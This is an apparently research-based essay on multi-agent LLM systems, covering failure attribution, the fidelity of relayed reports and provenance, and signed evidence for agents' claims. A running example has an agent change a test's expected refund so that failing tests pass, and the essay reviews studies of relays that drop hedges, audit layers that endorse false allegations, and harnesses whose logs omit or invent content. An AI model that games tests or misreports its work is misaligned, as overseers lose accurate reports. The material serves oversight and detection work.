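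A judge can also name the right agent but the wrong step. On TraceElephant, the judge with full records named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. It therefore blamed the right agent for the wrong step in at least 35.6% of runs, more than half of those in which it named the right agent. An engineer who acted on such an answer would work on the right agent but might fix the wrong thing. The answers can still be useful in aggregate. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault in the hand-built system, despite many mistakes on individual runs.

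The step that caused a failure is especially hard to find when it comes early. In runs of Magentic-One, one of TraceElephant's systems, the judge found the step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late mistake tends to leave a visible conflict in the record, while a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until later work fails. By then, several other agents may have repeated the error or built on it.

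### Introducing an error and passing it on

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how a repeated error misleads a judge. A group of agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. One agent's code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Every later message that mentions Quincy is wrong, and the last one is closest to the failure, but only the agent that misread the result introduced the error.

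The BLADE method tries to separate these cases. It first estimates which earlier messages each message relied on. For each agent decision, it then checks up to two of the most likely sources and judges whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on, or repaired one. A final judge reads these findings alongside the full log and may overrule them.

Across 1,228 failed runs, BLADE raised step accuracy from 52.0% to 57.6%, with each of five groups of runs counting equally. Information about which messages relied on which had mixed effects by itself, but adding checks on whether agents used their sources correctly improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups where Guo and colleagues tried this. There is less evidence from natural failures, because 1,044 of the runs had planted errors. On the 58 natural failures from the hand-built system, BLADE found the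 right step in 18 cases, compared with 14 for a judge that only read the log.

Correctly finding that an agent introduced an error doesn't show that the error caused the failure, since another agent may have repaired it or it may not have mattered. On the natural failures in Who&When, only 11.9% of the decisions that BLADE marked as introducing an error were decisive, about twice the rate for unmarked decisions (5.2%).

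An agent can also fail mainly because of the work it inherited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier work. A judge that looked only at the last agent's transcript could easily blame that agent for damage done before it started.

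### When several answers are defensible

Chen and colleagues blame the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and if a verifier should have caught an earlier mistake, they blame the verifier for missing it. Under their rule, the decisive failure in the refund case is D's decision to accept the code, because D had C's warning and could have sent the code back. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, it is A's miscount. Judges using different rules could therefore agree on every event in the transcript and still name different agents.

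People also disagree when they have no such rules to choose between. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct label, because analysts differ on how the run should have gone. One analyst may expect the agents to search the web first and blame the step that skipped the search. Another may think starting with code was fine and blame a later bug.

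MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs, was built to measure how much experts disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For each run, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed, explaining why and what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

MP-Bench therefore replaces the single correct label with a ranking, in which the steps that most experts marked come first. To test a judge, In and colleagues run it several times, rank its answers in the same way, and compare the two rankings using nDCG. This measure gives most credit for putting the experts' top steps near the top and equals 1 for a perfect match. On the hand-built system, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.44 for its top five steps, against 0.13 for random guessing.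 On shorter runs from automatically built systems, it scored 0.79 against 0.31. Combining three models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad at attribution by accepting only one answer. This is only partly convincing, because a judge that may give several answers, and gets credit for any that matches an expert's, has an easier task. Some of the experts' disagreement may also be error, since a step that only one of them marked could be a slip rather than a different view.

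Clearer labeling rules may also help. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one step under a shared definition, and their initial agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single label would hide the considerable disagreement that remains. When the cause is in doubt, a short list of candidate steps with reasons is more useful to an engineer than one step named with confidence.

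### What B can claim about the refunds

In the refund case, A's transcript begins with D's instruction to fix the refund function and "make all tests pass". If this wording was a mistake, and a better instruction would have led to working code, then D made the earliest decisive error. If the wording was acceptable, the earliest error was A's miscount. B's remark that the task did not call for the edit is also less certain than it looked. D presumably meant A to make the tests pass by repairing the code, but the instruction doesn't rule out changing a test.

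The company could test whether the instruction led A to tamper. Following Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposal, it would restore the files and running programs to their state just before message 212, change only D's instruction in the history that A sees, and let A continue. Because A may act differently each time, the company would do this many times with the changed instruction and equally often with the original. If A edited the test in 14 of 20 runs with the original instruction, but in only 3 of 20 with one that forbade changing tests, that would be good evidence that the wording mattered.

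These reruns couldn't show whether a better instruction would have prevented the miscount, because A had already written the function by message 212. To test that, the company would have to restart the run from before A wrote the function.

Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. In one experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed rarely and in 20 when they failed more often. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and restoring that position too removed the differences. The final grade never changed, and the experiment involved no language model, so the effect on an agent's behaviour is unknown. Still,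 the company should compare its restored runs with the original as well as with each other.

B has only read a transcript, so it can report what the transcript contains: "D told A to make all tests pass. At message 212, after a test had failed, A changed its expected refund from 20 to 21, and the test then passed." The transcript doesn't justify saying that A's edit caused the overpayments, or that D's instruction caused the edit. If the engineer wants to know the cause, B can list the instruction, the miscount, the edit and D's acceptance of the code as possible causes to test. Two of these are D's own decisions, so B should send the list directly to the engineer, not through D.

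## What changes when a report is passed on

If B sends its list of possible causes straight to the engineer, nobody can reword it on the way. But B's ordinary reports go through C, which cut three sentences about the edit to one line. A shorter report can still be faithful, so the changes that matter are those that alter what D would believe about A.

### Six changes to B's report

| Change | B wrote | D receives |
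| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost hedge | "The new value looks wrong, but I have not seen the refund policy." | "The new value is wrong." |
| Lost negation | "The task did not call for this." | "The task called for this." |
| Changed subject | "A changed the expected refund in a test" | "B changed the expected refund in a test" |
| Widened scope | "A changed the expected refund in a test" | "A changes tests when they fail" |
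| Dropped source | A report with B's name and a message number | The same charge with neither |
| Inference restated as an observation | "after the test had failed" | "so that it would pass" |

The bottom row is C's actual line, which presents A's purpose as something a reviewer saw.

Losing a negation or changing the subject makes the report false, and could clear A or incriminate B. Losing a hedge or the source may leave every remaining word true, but D can no longer tell how far to rely on the claim. Widening the scope makes a single edit sound like a habit, which is a much stronger reason to take A off refund work than anything in B's original report.

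D can't detect most of these changes from the line alone, because every altered sentence is as fluent as the original. Crude automatic checks can also miss them. A measure of overall similarity may rate "The task did not call for this" and "The task called for this" as close, because they share a topic and most of their words.

### The broken telephone

Early experiments on relaying used translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back up to 100 times, using each output as the next input. They then split each result into single facts and had another model check these against the original.

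One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, it described a bus being fined $50,000. After 50 rounds the bus was receiving compensation instead, and after 100 rounds the recipient was a small car. The figure of 50,000 survived throughout, but in the wrong currency.

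The models lost facts much faster when translating through Thai than through French, so translation caused part of the loss. But Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 articles in English, and the models lost facts there too. Stricter prompts and a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, both reduced the losses in translation. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and no pipeline relays a message 100 times. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of error that can build up than of how often C would make them.

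### What survives between agents

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a task closer to C's job. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash that it had received information from an AI agent and should share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains per text, each with 100 steps, and started a fresh conversation at every step.

The first text was a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 marked items such as names, sums, votes, quotations and hedges. On average 8.8 items survived, and most of the loss came within the first 20 relays. The city's name survived in every chain. About half of the hedges and speakers' claims were gone after a single relay, and quotations and percentages also disappeared quickly. This ranking of which items last longest is rough because it comes from one story with one place name and two hedges, but the early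 loss of hedges matters for a pipeline with only one or two relays.

The text shrank to about 50 words, so the relays mostly deleted material rather than replacing it. Asking the last model to write for a human reader restored almost nothing. People who read the relayed versions recalled fewer facts but rated the text as more credible and polished. A reader of C's line could make the same mistake, because the shortened text leaves out details that would prompt questions.

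Attributions were also lost. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a text that set out three views on data privacy, attributing each to some people. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three attributions remained on average, and the models had often reorganised the material into a framework with numbered parts. A similar change to B's report would put its contents under a heading such as "Test integrity issues", and D could no longer tell B's observation from B's opinion.

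### What the relay is told to do

Asking for "the important parts" suggests that a model can leave things out, so the wording of the instruction could explain much of this loss. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations that use language models, tested the effect of an instruction by rerunning an earlier telephone game with 15 agents in three versions. One version told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", another gave no instruction about accuracy, and the third asked them to be as inaccurate as possible.

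Messages drifted from the original significantly faster without the instruction to be accurate. The version with no instruction did not differ significantly from the deliberately inaccurate one (p = 0.079), but a result that close to the usual threshold doesn't show that the two were equal. The experiment measured overall similarity of meaning, which is a poor measure of whether single hedges or negations were preserved.

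*The PIMMUR Principles* treats the instruction to be careful as a flaw, because it made the agents a poor model of how people spread rumours. Adding that instruction to C's prompt would be an easy improvement for the refund company. If the prompt says only "summarise the review for the orchestrator", the company has no reason to expect the fidelity that researchers measured in models they had told to be careful.

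### Message format and the ability of the relay

With a capable model and a clear instruction, facts can survive several relays almost intact. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote task briefs with twelve invented facts each, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Six relays in a row had to reissue the complete brief, each seeing only the previous message. A strong model, called separately, then answered twelve questions from the relayed text, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

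Zeng tried five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON (a text format that stores data under named fields) with six fixed fields, lines of subject, relation and object, and lines of labelled values. When DeepSeek-v4-flash was the relaying model, at least 97.3% of facts survived six relays in every format. Prose with the instruction preserved every fact and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Giving each relay an extra question to answer barely changed these results.

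A model with 1.5 billion parameters did much worse, and format began to matter. With the precision instruction, it kept 96.2% of facts at the first step and 81.7% after six. With JSON, it had trouble filling in the fixed fields and kept only 80.0% at the first step. Facts that made it into a field tended to stay there, though, and the model lost just 4.7 points over the next five steps, compared with 21.8 for free prose.

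A name usually survived relaying whether or not it was correct. In some chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. The wrong name was still in the message after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on format, and the correct name survived about as often in chains where Zeng didn't change it. The error did no detectable damage to neighbouring facts. No other fact in the brief implied the right name, so the relays had nothing to correct the error with. An error that contradicts the rest of a message might survive at a different rate.

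These results should reassure a company whose relay is a strong model that forwards complete reports, but they are less reassuring about C, which has to condense them. Zeng cites a study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work, and suggests that drops like this happen only when the relay is weak or the stages transform the content. Zeng's twelve facts also had definite answers, so a relay could score 100% on facts like them even if it removed every "probably" from the reports it passed on.

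### Whether certainty keeps rising

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, directly measured the loss of words like "probably". They asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and conflicting answers counted as ties.

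People disagree a good deal about such comparisons, so Belem and colleagues checked the judge against 129 people. Its ratings correlated with the group's average at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but its rating of any single sentence is noisy.

Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific sentences and lowered certainty more often on the medical ones. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 27.4% of medical paraphrases, only slightly less than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 29.1%.

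When models paraphrased their own output five times, nearly all the change in scientific sentences came in the first rewrite, but in medical sentences increases in certainty kept accumulating. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly flat.

B's reports probably resemble the medical sentences more than the scientific ones. Both describe a particular case that the relay knows nothing else about, and both can contain many qualifications. The radiology sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific ones, so each rewrite had more of them to lose. Belem and colleagues offer this difference only as a possible explanation, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on reports about agents.

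Explicit instructions helped less with certainty than with facts. Models were told to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty. Even so, 40.1% of their scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty, down from 50.6% without those instructions. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, so a company that looked only at the average change would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

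Firm statements can also weaken. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to absolute. On a scale where 10 is total certainty, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found a similar weakening in handoffs between working agents. It used safety blockers, findings that should stop an action, and first confirmed that models recognised them when given the full context. After a handoff, a blocker's subject could remain but with less force, so that "Do not release this code until someone restores the test" might become "the test may need attention".

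C could therefore drop B's doubt about the refund policy and soften B's firm statement about message 212 in the same summary. Checking only for exaggeration would miss the second change.

### Why a relay cannot add information

Even a perfect relay has a ceiling. Let X be what A did, Y be B's report, and Z be the line that C writes. If C knows nothing about A's behaviour except what B reported, then X can affect Z only through Y, which information theorists write as X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality then states that

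I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, D can't learn more about A's behaviour from C's line than from B's report. This holds even if C rewrites the report, reasons about it at length or asks another model to polish it.

The inequality is about averages, so C could correct a mistaken report by luck, but not reliably. It limits only the information available to D, not how much of it D uses, so C may still help D considerably by moving the message number to the front or removing clutter.

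Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report results that at first seem to show relays doing better than this. They ran 500 chains of models answering questions in ten fields and scored each answer for unsupported claims, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In chains of three, the average score improved from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, though factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

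Each of these agents received the original question and all earlier answers, and could also draw on what it had learned in training, which would help with a question about photosynthesis, for example. But C's only evidence about message 212 is B's report, so the improvement that Jamshidi and colleagues observed gives no reason to expect C to correct B's mistakes.

If C can open A's transcript, X reaches Z by a second route that doesn't pass through B, and the inequality no longer limits C to the information about X in B's report. C could look up message 212, restore the two values, or discover that B had misread the edit. C would then no longer be a relay in the strict sense, because part of its line would be its own report.

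Access to the transcript helps only if C uses it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) examined an LLM layer that was supposed to audit reports from other agents. It almost never made an allegation of its own, but it endorsed a large share of the false ones it received. The study traced this reliance on incoming reports to a single clause in the required report format. Deleting the clause, with the auditor's observations unchanged, removed the reliance, but whether this helped overall depended on how accurate the incoming reports were. A company should therefore not count C's agreement as a check merely because C was allowed to open the transcript.

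### Four relays in a row

Suppose B's report reaches D through four relays, each of which passes on only a yes or no about whether A tampered with a test. Each relay reverses the answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. D receives B's original answer if the number of reversals is even, since a second reversal undoes the first.

If pₙ is the probability that the answer matches B's after n relays, then

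pₙ = 0.95 pₙ₋₁ + 0.05 (1 − pₙ₋₁).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives pₙ − ½ = 0.9 (pₙ₋₁ − ½), so each relay removes a tenth of the answer's advantage over a coin toss. Starting from p₀ = 1, four relays leave

p₄ = (1 + 0.9⁴) / 2 = 0.828.

B's reports are much weaker evidence by the time they reach D, even though the relayed answer matches B's 82.8% of the time. B reports 80% of bad runs and 5% of innocent ones. After the relays, D receives a charge in 0.80 × 0.828 + 0.20 × 0.172 = 69.7% of bad runs, and in 0.05 × 0.828 + 0.95 × 0.172 = 20.5% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 3.4. With the earlier base rate of 1%, the chance that a charge is right falls from 13.9% to 3.3%.

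At the refund company, where 5% of tasks involve tampering, B's report removes an average of 0.120 bits of D's uncertainty about a task. After the four relays, the report removes only 0.038 bits, less than a third as much.

Real relays probably err more often in one direction than the other, and which direction matters a lot. The table keeps the 5% error rate at each of the four relays and applies it to the company's 1,000 tasks a month.

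| Errors the relays make | True charges reaching D | False charges reaching D | Share of charges that are right | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 48 | 45.7% | 16 |
| They lose charges | 33 | 39 | 45.7% | 16 |
| They turn clearances into charges | 42 | 215 | 16.3% | 3.7 |
| Both | 35 | 195 | 15.2% | 3.4 |

Charges become less reliable almost entirely because some clearances turn into charges when they are passed on, since B clears about ten times as many tasks as it reports. If the relays only lose charges, the ones that arrive are as reliable as before, but the share of clean-looking tasks that have a tampered test rises from 1.1% to 1.9%.

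The evidence suggests that reports lose allegations more often than they gain false ones. The audit layer in *Audit Without Verification* rarely invented an allegation. Messages also go missing for mechanical reasons. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), which counted losses in the software around working agents, found that cutting results off at a fixed length had damaged 34% of them in one set of 720 runs. In another set, 98 of 554 workers passed on nothing, and the next stage treated the missing output as "nothing found".

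Dropping a hedge can have the same effect as inventing an accusation. If B writes "A may have changed the test, but I could not confirm it", and C writes "A changed the test", D receives an accusation that B never made. A yes-or-no model cannot represent this error, and the results on certainty suggest it is common.

The relays' errors are probably also not independent or spread evenly across the steps. Two copies of one model may misread the same sentence in the same way. Much of the loss came at the first step for Ghafouri and Ferrara's hedges, Belem and colleagues' scientific sentences, and most of Zeng's formats under the strong relay, so removing the third and fourth relays might help less than the formula implies.

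### A test of fidelity

The company can measure C's error rate instead of assuming one by giving C reports whose wording the company controls. It doesn't need to know what any agent really did. It could write 200 reports in B's style with invented agents, values and message numbers, so that neither C nor a grader can fill a gap by guessing. Some should be hedged and others firm, and some should clear the agent. Pairs that differ in one respect, such as "changed" and "probably changed", or "did not call for" and "called for", would show whether C preserves that difference.

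C then relays every report several times under its normal prompt, and the company keeps each message. The company repeats this with chains of two and four relays to see whether errors accumulate. It records a missing or truncated message as a separate type of failure, never as a clearance.

Next, a program splits each message into single claims. In Jamshidi and colleagues' method, a model proposes the claims, and fixed rules then remove duplicates, complete broken clauses and replace pronouns with names. For reports about agents, the splitter must keep hedges and sources attached to each claim. If it reduces "B thinks the new value is wrong" to "the new value is wrong", the test introduces the kind of error it is meant to detect. Running the splitter and grader on the original reports first would expose this. Zeng did not calibrate the question-answering grader that way, and notes that some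 of the apparent loss at the first step could be the grader's misreading.

Each claim then gets four separate scores. C's line about A shows why one total would be a poor substitute:

| Score | What the company compares | "A altered a test so that it would pass" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Agent, action, values, negations, anything added | Right agent and action; both values missing; purpose added |
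| Certainty | Whether each claim is firmer or weaker than B's | The edit is as firm as in B's report; the purpose is firm without support |
| Attribution | B's name, the message number, observation or inference | All missing |
| Scope | One edit or a habit, one test or several | Preserved |

Exact matching works for names and values. For the rest of the content, a grader can check whether B's claim implies C's and whether C's implies B's. If only B's claim implies C's, C has left something out, and if only C's implies B's, C has added something. Measuring changes in certainty requires the blind comparison in both orders that Belem and colleagues used, with increases and decreases counted separately so that they don't cancel out. People should check a sample of these judgments.

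Each relayed version has to be compared with the original report. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks at each stage whether an agent's output keeps the support status, source and evidence that the agent received, along with an up-to-date list of the agents that have handled the claim. This helps find the stage where an error enters the record. But if the first agent to relay a claim changes its source and the next three copy the change exactly, those three all pass.

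The company can send the same reports through C in three forms. In the first, C writes free text with an instruction to preserve names, numbers, negations and hedges. In the second, C fills in fields for the agent, the action, the message number, the reporter's certainty and what the reporter had not seen. In the third, the software copies B's words exactly and C may only add a note beside them.

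Zeng's results suggest that free text with a careful instruction will work as well as fields if C is a strong model, and that fields may help a weak model over a long chain. Fields also make a missing hedge easier to notice, because an empty field is visible while a sentence without its hedge still looks complete. But they could produce false precision if C has to turn "looks wrong" into "high", "medium" or "low".

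Software that copies text verbatim preserves its wording, so the test should focus on which sentences are chosen. If C may choose which sentence to quote, it can quote B's accusation exactly and leave out B's doubt. Copying all three of B's sentences avoids this and takes only about 40 words, compared with 12,000 for the transcript. For longer reports, the company would have to decide which parts C must always include. The hedges and the list of what B had not seen are good candidates.

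With 200 reports, an error rate of 5% would have a margin of about three percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large difference between the forms but not a small one. The company should also record what D does with each message, in addition to the other scores. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, authorisation checks sharply reduced forbidden actions, but the handoff documents stayed as degraded as before. If D always asks a person to open the transcript, a badly distorted line and a faithful one lead to the same action, so the company can detect the difference only by scoring the line itself.

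## Tracing a claim to its source and evidence

The company can score C's lines against B's reports only if it has kept the reports, and D also needs access to them while the pipeline is running. If C's line comes with a record of its source, D can check B's words, and perhaps message 212, before deciding anything.

Such a record may show who sent a message, what material the reporter had, and whether that material supports the claim. These are separate questions, because B may have written the report but seen only A's final message, or it may have had the whole transcript and misread it.

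A digital signature verifies only who signed a message and what it said. To sign a report, B's software combines the text with a secret key to produce a code. Anyone with B's public key can check that the code matches the text, and it will no longer match if someone removes even a "probably". D can therefore confirm that the holder of B's key signed exactly these words, but B could have signed them without ever opening A's transcript.

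### Signed and unsigned messages

Without signatures, a receiver may be unable to tell who said what. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a founding paper on computer systems with faulty parts. In its example, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another which order they received. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who can send any message. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. A lieutenant knows who sent him each message, but he can't verify what the sender reports about anyone else's messages.

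Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. If the second lieutenant is the traitor, the commander may order both to attack, and the second lieutenant may tell the first that the order was to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, he may order the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully reports his order to the first. In both cases, the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from the second lieutenant.

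The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to act the same way in both. He must attack when the commander is loyal, so he also attacks when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow the "retreat" order he received directly. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, and no rule for weighing the messages can prevent it.

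D could end up in the first lieutenant's position. Suppose B sends its verdict to both C and D so that they can compare. The verdict D receives from B is that A tampered with a test, but C reports that B found the work clean. Either B gave two different verdicts or C misreported one, and D can't determine which. In the company's actual pipeline, D receives reports only from C, so it wouldn't detect a conflict.

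Lamport et al.'s "The Byzantine Generals Problem" proves that reaching agreement with unsigned messages requires more than 3m parties if up to m of them may be traitors, so one traitor requires four parties and two require seven. Four are enough for one traitor because the commander's three lieutenants can tell each other what order they received and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three messages each loyal lieutenant has are true. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three messages and reach the same result.

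Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge a signature, a treacherous lieutenant can't fake a signed "retreat" order from the commander, so two conflicting signed orders show that the commander is a traitor. The loyal lieutenants can then agree however many traitors there are, provided the messages go round enough times.

The receivers agree only on what the commander said, though. B could sign a false report and send it to all of them, and they would all agree on it. B's signature also covers only B's exact text, so receivers can't use it to verify C's summary unless C forwards the signed report too. Nor does the signature prevent C from withholding a report. Lamport and his co-authors assume that receivers can detect a missing message. The company could meet that assumption by having B sign a numbered report for every task, including tasks with no problems to report.

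### Recording what a claim came from

A record has to link B's report to its inputs to show what B was given. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a vocabulary for this. It describes entities (things such as documents), activities that use and produce them, and agents responsible for those activities. In the refund case, B's review is an activity that used A's transcript and produced B's report. C's summarising is another activity, which used the report and produced the line. D can follow these links from the line back to the transcript. If B had seen only A's final message, the links would end at that message instead.

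*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents. It treats each call to a model or a tool as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. Its software records these while the agents work, including the link when one agent's output goes into another's prompt. Someone who finds a bad decision can trace it back to the prompt behind it, or forward to the work that relied on it. Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow that ran across local devices, cloud services and supercomputers, and showed that it could answer such queries. They did not measure how often the links are wrong.

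A PROV link is still an assertion by whoever wrote it. Even an accurate link from B's report to A's transcript shows only that B's review used the transcript, and B could have used it but skipped message 212.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* requires each agent to return a claim's provenance fields (support status, source, evidence and handlers) along with its own wording of the claim. The experiment used claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. It passed each claim through five agents running small models and asked every agent for a "verified" summary, although none had anything to verify the claim with.

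When the same model ran all five stages and received only text, a small classifier judged that 62.7% of the final claims still meant the same as the original. With the provenance fields, 97.0% did. In a chain of five different models, the figure rose from 31.3% to 95.7%, and unsupported additions fell from 59% to 3% of each final text. Some of this gain may come from the format, because only the agents with provenance fields had to return structured data. The study did not test the components separately.

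The models didn't reliably preserve the fields either. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B returned all of them correctly only 64.6% of the time. The company could avoid these losses by having the software copy the fields. But the framework doesn't check any claim, so if B cites the wrong message, D receives the wrong message number even when every field is copied correctly.

### Tool receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's claims against records the model didn't write. When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as names or prices, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. The software signs the receipt with a key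 the model never sees, then gives the model the output and the receipt's number.

The model labels each claim in its answer as a direct reading of the output, an inference, a comparison, something from an outside source, a statement that nothing was found, or unsupported. For claims that rest on a tool call, it cites a receipt, and a program checks the claim against that receipt. If the receipt records three emails from Alice, "five emails" and "no emails" both fail the check. "Alice seems worried" stays labelled as an inference, and the program checks only that there were emails from Alice.

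Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, of which 1,200 contained an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a tool had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Where the system had no access to an agent's tool calls, it fetched the web pages the agent cited, and caught 78.4% of invented addresses. A receipt or a second check easily exposes these errors, so we can infer little from these rates about how well the system catches subtler ones, such as a misleading description of a real result.

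For the refund company, the most useful receipt would be for B's reading of A's transcript. If B opens the transcript through a tool, the receipt shows when B opened it and contains a hash of exactly what the tool returned, so D could tell whether B had the complete transcript. Receipts for A's tool calls would help less. They would confirm A's statement that all 48 tests pass, because the tests did pass after A changed one of them.

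In the receipt format Basu prints, the signature covers the hash of the output but not the result count or the key facts, which the program compares with the claims. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count or the facts without invalidating the signature. The same secret key also both creates and checks the signatures, so anyone able to check a receipt could forge one.

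### Messages that carry their evidence

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM* (short for Proof-Carrying Messages), describes a protocol that lets a receiver check a claim without holding any secret. It works as follows:

1. An agent asks to run a command. A separate service, the signer, records the request in a log that the agent can't write to.
2. A program outside the agent's control runs the command and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the command itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
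3. The agent writes a message with a claim, such as "this test command passed", and attaches the log records behind it. The signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signature, checks that each record is in the log, and checks that the records establish the claim.

Checking that a record is in the log takes little data. The log combines the hashes of its records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. To show that a record is in the log, the sender supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the final hash, about 20 for a log of a million records.

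A claim then counts as proven only if a record from someone other than the agent establishes it. It counts as unproven if the evidence is missing or is the agent's own report, and as failed if the evidence is forged, contradicts the claim or contains no matching event.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs, including 712 lies of 16 kinds. PCM accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643 of the lies (90.3%), because a signed lie still has a valid signature. Ghosh also modelled six existing protocols from their specifications, and they accepted between 504 and all 712 of the lies. PCM marked as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report.

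Two of the four hypotheses that Ghosh set in advance failed. The first was that PCM would accept no lies. It accepted 10, all of which relied on stale evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the tests had failed. The second was that PCM would prove at least 99% of well-supported honest claims. It proved 76 of 78, or about 97%. The other two were claims to have reached a web server that had answered with an error, and PCM rejected both messages.

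The 1.4% figure probably makes the protocol look somewhat better than it is. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and an earlier version of the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed three faults and repeated the test on a slightly larger set, made up mostly of the same lies.

PCM also wouldn't catch A. A claim that tests passed means a particular command ran and reported success, as it did for A's 48 tests. Ghosh acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out agents that truthfully report a pass on tests chosen to be meaningless. B couldn't use PCM to prove its accusation either, because each claim has to be about the sender's own run and cite records from that run. A's own message could include proof that A wrote a particular test file, which would at least point D to that file.

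### Who writes the record

PCM depends on a signer outside the agent's control. In most pipelines, the only record comes from the harness, the scaffolding that runs an agent's tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it. The other thirteen have no such log. Language models made these judgments, and a model from a second company also found no framework that qualified.

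A log that reveals tampering can still contain false entries. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness's log, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so later edits can be detected. They then made the harness omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the entries were already false when the harness wrote them.

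Records also lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records lacked tool calls that the model had requested, either for this reason or for one other. What remains in these records is accurate, with no sign that anything is missing.

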